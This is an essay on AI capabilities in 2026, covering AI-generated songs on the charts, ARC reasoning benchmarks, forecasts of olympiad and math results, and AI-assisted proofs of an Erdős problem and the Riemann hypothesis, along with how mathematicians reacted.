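AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected a machine to write a song good enough for the American Top 40 by 2029 and a best-selling novel by 2032, according to Alexander. The song may come slightly earlier than they forecast. By August 2026, "Rubberz", a song released by the rapper Fenix Flexin, had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) calls it apparently the first AI-generated song on that chart. The rapper denied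 using AI, but Treblo's own detector classified the song as very likely made with its music program, and a co-founder of the company seemed to confirm it. Stereogum's critic called the song "genuinely terrible" despite its popularity.

In November 2026 a ballad by an "AI musician" called MEOMURU spent three days at number one on Melon, a major South Korean chart, ahead of new releases by idol groups. According to The Korea Daily's *'0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026), AI produced the melody, arrangement and vocals, while two experienced songwriters wrote the lyrics and set the overall direction.

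Most machine-made music has few listeners. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it made up more than half of the tracks uploaded each day to Deezer, a French streaming service, but little of the listening. This doesn't prove that listeners reject it, because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services that October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. One track is not much, but 74% of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

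There is less evidence for books. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that AI-generated books have become popular on self-publishing sites such as Kindle, but that is well short of producing a best-seller. They estimate that training a model on one author's works and generating 100,000 words costs a median of $81, about 0.3% of what their human writers would charge. This excludes the work of turning the output into a publishable novel. Some machine writing may also go unidentified in sales figures. One fantasy author's use of AI was discovered only because a published novel still contained a prompt asking for another writer's style.

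### Sameness, selection and the wish for a human author

Critics of machine creativity object that works written with AI become more alike. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research which found that relying on AI for creative writing made the results collectively less diverse. The poems Davis read show similarities of this kind. All five imitations of T. S. Eliot contained the word "city" or "cityscape", and 42 of the 49 poems that were not simply copied from Chaucer used four-line stanzas.

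The objection that models' writing is too similar concerns their ability, and blind tests are poorly suited to detecting the problem. If a program wrote almost the same good poem for everyone, each copy might win its own comparison, and only someone who read them together would notice. The best reply is that training on a particular author removed much of the models' usual style, so the sameness is partly a default setting. But a model trained that way produces more of a style that already exists. Even if every writer used a different model, their work would vary without introducing new styles.

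Another objection about ability is that people supply the taste by choosing and editing the output. This clearly applies to the Korean ballad. SIQA's *AI Music Intelligence Report* (2026) found a meaningful human contribution in 86% of the songs submitted to its AI music chart, though SIQA promotes such music and counted only its own submissions. Figueiredo and colleagues used songs that people had thought worth posting. The market also selects hits from a very large pool. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks. If one in a million could become a hit, that would be about 42 songs, so a few successes reveal little about the typical track.

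Human selection doesn't explain every result. Porter and Machery kept the first poems ChatGPT wrote, and their readers still preferred them. Human songwriters also work with producers and discard most of their ideas, so a work can be creative even if someone helped with selection. But that help makes hits by people using AI weak evidence that a machine could have produced them alone.

The wish for a human author concerns demand for AI work. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and 80% wanted labels on AI music. Among streaming users, 60% wanted fully AI-generated songs kept off the main charts and 41% wanted to be able to filter them out. The share of Americans who expected AI to play a significant role in making music fell by 11 points in a year, to 51%, even as the programs improved and their songs began to appear on the charts. Some respondents may have answered according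 to what they hoped would happen.

People's behavior is less consistent. "Rubberz" stayed popular as evidence of its origin mounted, and the Korean ballad reached number one under the name of an AI musician. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) explains that researchers can separate the effect of authorship from that of quality by telling some listeners who composed a piece, telling others nothing and misleading the rest. If listeners rate the same music lower when they think a machine made it, the difference comes from their preferences rather than the machine's ability.

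The argument from lived experience combines a claim about ability with a claim about demand. The first is that a program without feelings can't write moving music, which Hofstadter's own reaction to the mazurka contradicts. The second is that people want music to come from someone who has felt something. Hofstadter, who had always heard music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", still wanted that after EMI had fooled the faculty at Eastman.

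## Abstract reasoning: puzzles, olympiad problems and open mathematics

Abstract reasoning is easier to test than creative work such as songs and poems, because anyone can check the answer to a puzzle and mathematicians can check a proof. Even so, the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect a machine to match the best Putnam contestants until 2050, or to produce publishable research mathematics until 2059.

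### Puzzles that memory should not solve

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill with enough data. He preferred to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. To test this, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs that rely on memory.

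Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and its output, and asks for the output that goes with a new input. A small invented example might go like this:

- The first input has a red block of four squares in the top left corner, a blue block of two squares and a single green square. Its output is one red square.
- The second input has a red block of two squares in the top left corner and a blue bar of five squares at the bottom. Its output is one blue square.
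- The new input has a green block of three squares in the top left corner and a yellow block of six at the bottom.

After the first pair, the rule might be "always answer red", "give the colour of the shape in the top left corner" or "give the colour of the largest shape". The second pair rules out all but the last, so the answer is one yellow square, although yellow appeared in neither example. The solver must be able to see squares as objects and compare them, but needs no language or general knowledge. The next puzzle uses a different rule, so remembering this one doesn't help much.

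Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original set and together solved all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that now runs the tests. Language models did badly until 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, three months later. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in it without training, but up to ten people tried each one, so some may be hard for a typical person.

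By November 2026, models had nearly solved both sets. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 98.5% on the original puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the foundation's competition for systems that had to run offline on limited hardware scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. Several copies of an open language model each wrote and tested a small program to turn inputs into outputs. The system then inspected the solutions and revised the answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics chips for twelve hours. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

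A program that has to reproduce all the examples can't succeed by recalling an old answer. But a model trained on many similar puzzles may have learned which rules are likely, and its score doesn't show how much that helped.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, makes such preparation less useful by replacing the puzzles with small games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a list of legal actions and a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions a program uses on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A program gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

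When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. In July, ARC Prize recorded 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and, about two weeks later, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

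In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, using features built by the model's own developer. Later models show the same gap:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
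|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the other setup seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

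ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation had wrongly expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even if they eventually finished the games. About 500 members of the public set the human baseline. On 96% of levels, Astra with the memory features used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. It worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in its own shorthand. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan for moving coloured parts of a mechanism in order.

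Older models could do better than their official scores. In July, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan moves. Without retraining, the models scored 99% on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, because developers can study the public games and the team reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, these models had much of the ability two months before Astra came out.

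These scores don't carry over to every kind of reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3 but plays chess only about as well as a strong club player.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not general intelligence, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can create new ideas. This response resembles the AI effect, but ARC Prize had said when it launched the games that a full score would not prove general intelligence. It sees its job as measuring whatever gap remains between machines and people. The drawback is that no score can settle the argument, because sceptics would have to concede only when nobody could devise another test that people pass and machines fail.

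### An olympiad medal years ahead of forecast

Nobody seems to have polled experts on when machines would solve ARC, but forecasters did predict when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The question was part of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters' median year was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030.

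AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Their Brier scores on the question are therefore:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- specialists: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1. Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one bad score proves little. But the forecasters also underestimated AI on three other tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

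| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have made all four mistakes, so they are not independent. Across the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Many of those questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, and a simple rule that predicted no change beat the typical individual forecaster. Expecting little change usually works well, but it led to poor forecasts about AI.

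Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025, about 35 mathematicians met in Berkeley to write new ones, each bringing one or two research-level problems. A graduate student who took part recalls in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that o3 and a related model solved many of them within 15 minutes.

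The best FrontierMath score was 2% until OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. An online survey asked 421 people, most of them early in careers related to AI, what the best score would be at the end of 2025. Their median answer was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The organisers updated the scores they showed respondents several weeks after the survey opened, so some people may have started from 2% and others from 24%, and the accuracy of the combined median may be partly luck. Forecasting from 24% was also easier than predicting o3's result would have been, because it required a rise of only 16 points in a year, whereas o3 had added 22 at once.

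In 2026 the olympiad stopped being a useful test of the best systems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores in July. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

### Points one unit apart

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a strong student can find in a few hours, whereas a research problem may have none, and nobody can say in advance which methods will help. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

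The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An obvious arrangement is a square grid with neighbours one unit apart. A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 points and 19,800 such pairs.

Another distance occurs far more often in the same grid. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of one square across and eight up has length √(1 + 64) = √65. A step of four across and seven up has the same length, because 16 + 49 is also 65. Counting every direction, a point in the middle of the grid has 16 others at this distance but only four immediate neighbours. The whole grid has 72,144 pairs of points separated by √65. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes one unit makes all of these unit distances.

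Larger grids contain lengths that arise in even more ways, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make the number of pairs grow much faster than this. For any fixed ε above zero, however small, he expected every large enough set of n points to have at most n<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs one unit apart.

A computer can't refute the conjecture by trying arrangements, because it allows exceptions among small sets and doesn't specify how large a set must be before the limit applies. A disproof needs a method for building ever larger arrangements and a proof that they keep exceeding the limit for some fixed ε. Finding that method may require ideas from outside geometry. For example, the number 65 works well because it is the sum of two squares in more than one way, a fact from number theory.

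In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten other major open problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of these problems, none of which mathematicians had solved.

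### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came in November. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many lie below a given number. For a million, the formula gives about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that such errors stay small. For primes below x, the error would be at most (√x × ln x) / (8π), or about 550 when x is a million.

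Riemann's own statement is about the zeta function, a formula closely connected with the primes. Each point where the function equals zero adds a ripple to the distribution of primes. Apart from some with negligible effect, the zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the further right a zero lies, the larger its ripple. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its middle line, at ½.

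AI approached the hypothesis in three steps within four months:

- In August, a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove were on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes.
- By October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the right-hand edge of the strip. Human experts unpacked the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).
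- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

After the August result, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a reasonable reading of the mathematics. The hypothesis covers every zero, so a single exception would refute it, and a proof for two-thirds of them need not lead to a proof for the rest. But the result was also evidence of what Claude could do, and as evidence it was a better guide to what happened in November than the article implied.

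Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it to one where he thought he could combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end of the argument.

They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out that people still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. That is much less work than reading the proof, because it involves only the statement and its definitions. The organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

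Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The experts on the LEAP panel, whose broader forecasts put artificial general intelligence decades away, had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the seven by 2040. Their Brier score on that question is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is good, but the score doesn't reflect how early the proof came. If the yearly chance had been constant from 2026 to 2040, their forecast would imply only about a 6% chance for 2026, since 0.94<sup>15</sup> is about 0.40.

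According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who follows AI closely, had estimated about a month earlier that people and AI would settle the hypothesis together around 2050. He was right about the collaboration, but if 2050 was his best guess, it was about 24 years too late. He made the estimate after OpenAI's first large batch of results, so knowing the recent evidence was not enough to get the date right. Forecasters have no score to extrapolate for an unsolved problem. One missing idea may delay a solution for a century, and nobody can tell from outside how close that idea is.

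### How mathematicians changed their minds

In early 2026 many mathematicians still thought AI could not do their work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as saying in February that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" and that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger agreed but was more cautious about the future, since a few months earlier he would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem. He compared AI to a graduate student at the start of a career.

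Hairer may have accurately described what he had seen, but calling mathematics "safe" assumed that the limits of current systems would last. Economists had made the same mistake about driving. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture three months after Hairer's remark. Someone could still argue that the model only combined known ideas, but much human mathematics does the same.

By August, few doubted that AI could do useful research, and mathematicians disagreed mainly about what this meant for them. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to new graduate students. To the interviewer's surprise, many were optimistic, at least about the near future. A fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways and seemed to expect it to complement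 rather than replace them.

A larger survey found a much gloomier mood among people without permanent jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at MIT, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in late October. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs. Among their findings:

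- About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.
- More than three-quarters said the speed of AI progress had reduced their motivation to do research.
- 76.3% expected more difficulty in getting an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).
- More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so.
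- About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

DeepTech explains both of the last two findings by arguing that young researchers compete for jobs on their publications, so they buy tools they dislike for fear of falling behind.

Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, goes further than the evidence in taking the survey to show that the field is dying. People who were worried about AI were more likely to answer a questionnaire about it and pass it on, and respondents who gave a lower chance of staying had not necessarily decided to leave. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October manuscripts, and everyone answered before the Riemann proof, so opinion may have become gloomier since.

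The survey covered careers rather than dates, so it can't be compared directly with the forecasts. But it does show opinions changing within months, which the surveys of AI researchers rarely showed. Mathematicians could try the systems on problems they knew well, and their livelihoods depended on how capable the systems were. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at Bristol, suspected that such circumstances affect opinions, so in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) he asked colleagues about their place in the profession and the economy as well as their views on AI. Secure professors and students looking for work may reasonably feel differently about the same results.

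After November, even secure mathematicians took notice. Hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The article raises the question of whether to call such results achievements or shocks.

### Choosing problems and building theories

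Many mathematicians now see deciding what to prove as the human part of their work. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* argues that finding a problem worth solving, or seeing that an existing framework is the wrong one, takes "mathematical taste", which is harder to replicate than solving problems. It describes current systems as able to solve competition problems and verify existing proofs. That description is out of date, but the argument about taste doesn't depend on it.

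The results of 2026 are consistent with the argument that machines lack taste, but they are weak evidence for it, because people had asked the machines to solve problems and not to find new ones. Erdős posed his problem in 1946 and Riemann posed his in 1859. OpenAI gave its model a list of existing problems, and Alpöge chose the direction of the search.

Two examples, however, suggest that AI systems have some sense of what is worth pursuing. When an Anthropic staff member asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it made progress on a related problem that experts already considered important. Astra invented its own notation for unfamiliar games, which is a very small version of building a framework. Neither amounts to founding a new branch of mathematics.

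The unreadable Riemann proof supports the argument better. Mathematicians build theories partly to make difficult facts follow in a few steps from ideas they already understand. Claude and Alpöge produced a correct proof without such a theory, and their attempt to explain it failed. If people now find concepts that reduce it to a few hundred pages, they will have contributed something the machine did not. But the proof was only two weeks old in early December, and a later model might find those concepts first.

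Taste is also hard to test because it has no answer key. Mathematicians judge a question or a theory by what others do with it, which may take decades to become clear. A fair test would mix questions proposed by models with questions from people, hide who wrote each one, and record which ones specialists chose to work on. Even this test would measure only what interests specialists now, and they might overlook a question whose importance emerged later.

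Even if choosing problems remains a human job, it may not provide work for many mathematicians. Students usually learn to judge problems by spending years solving them, often starting with minor ones picked by an adviser. Those are the problems AI can now solve most easily. Universities could still want people who judge problems well, but have no obvious way to train them and little reason to hire as many as before.
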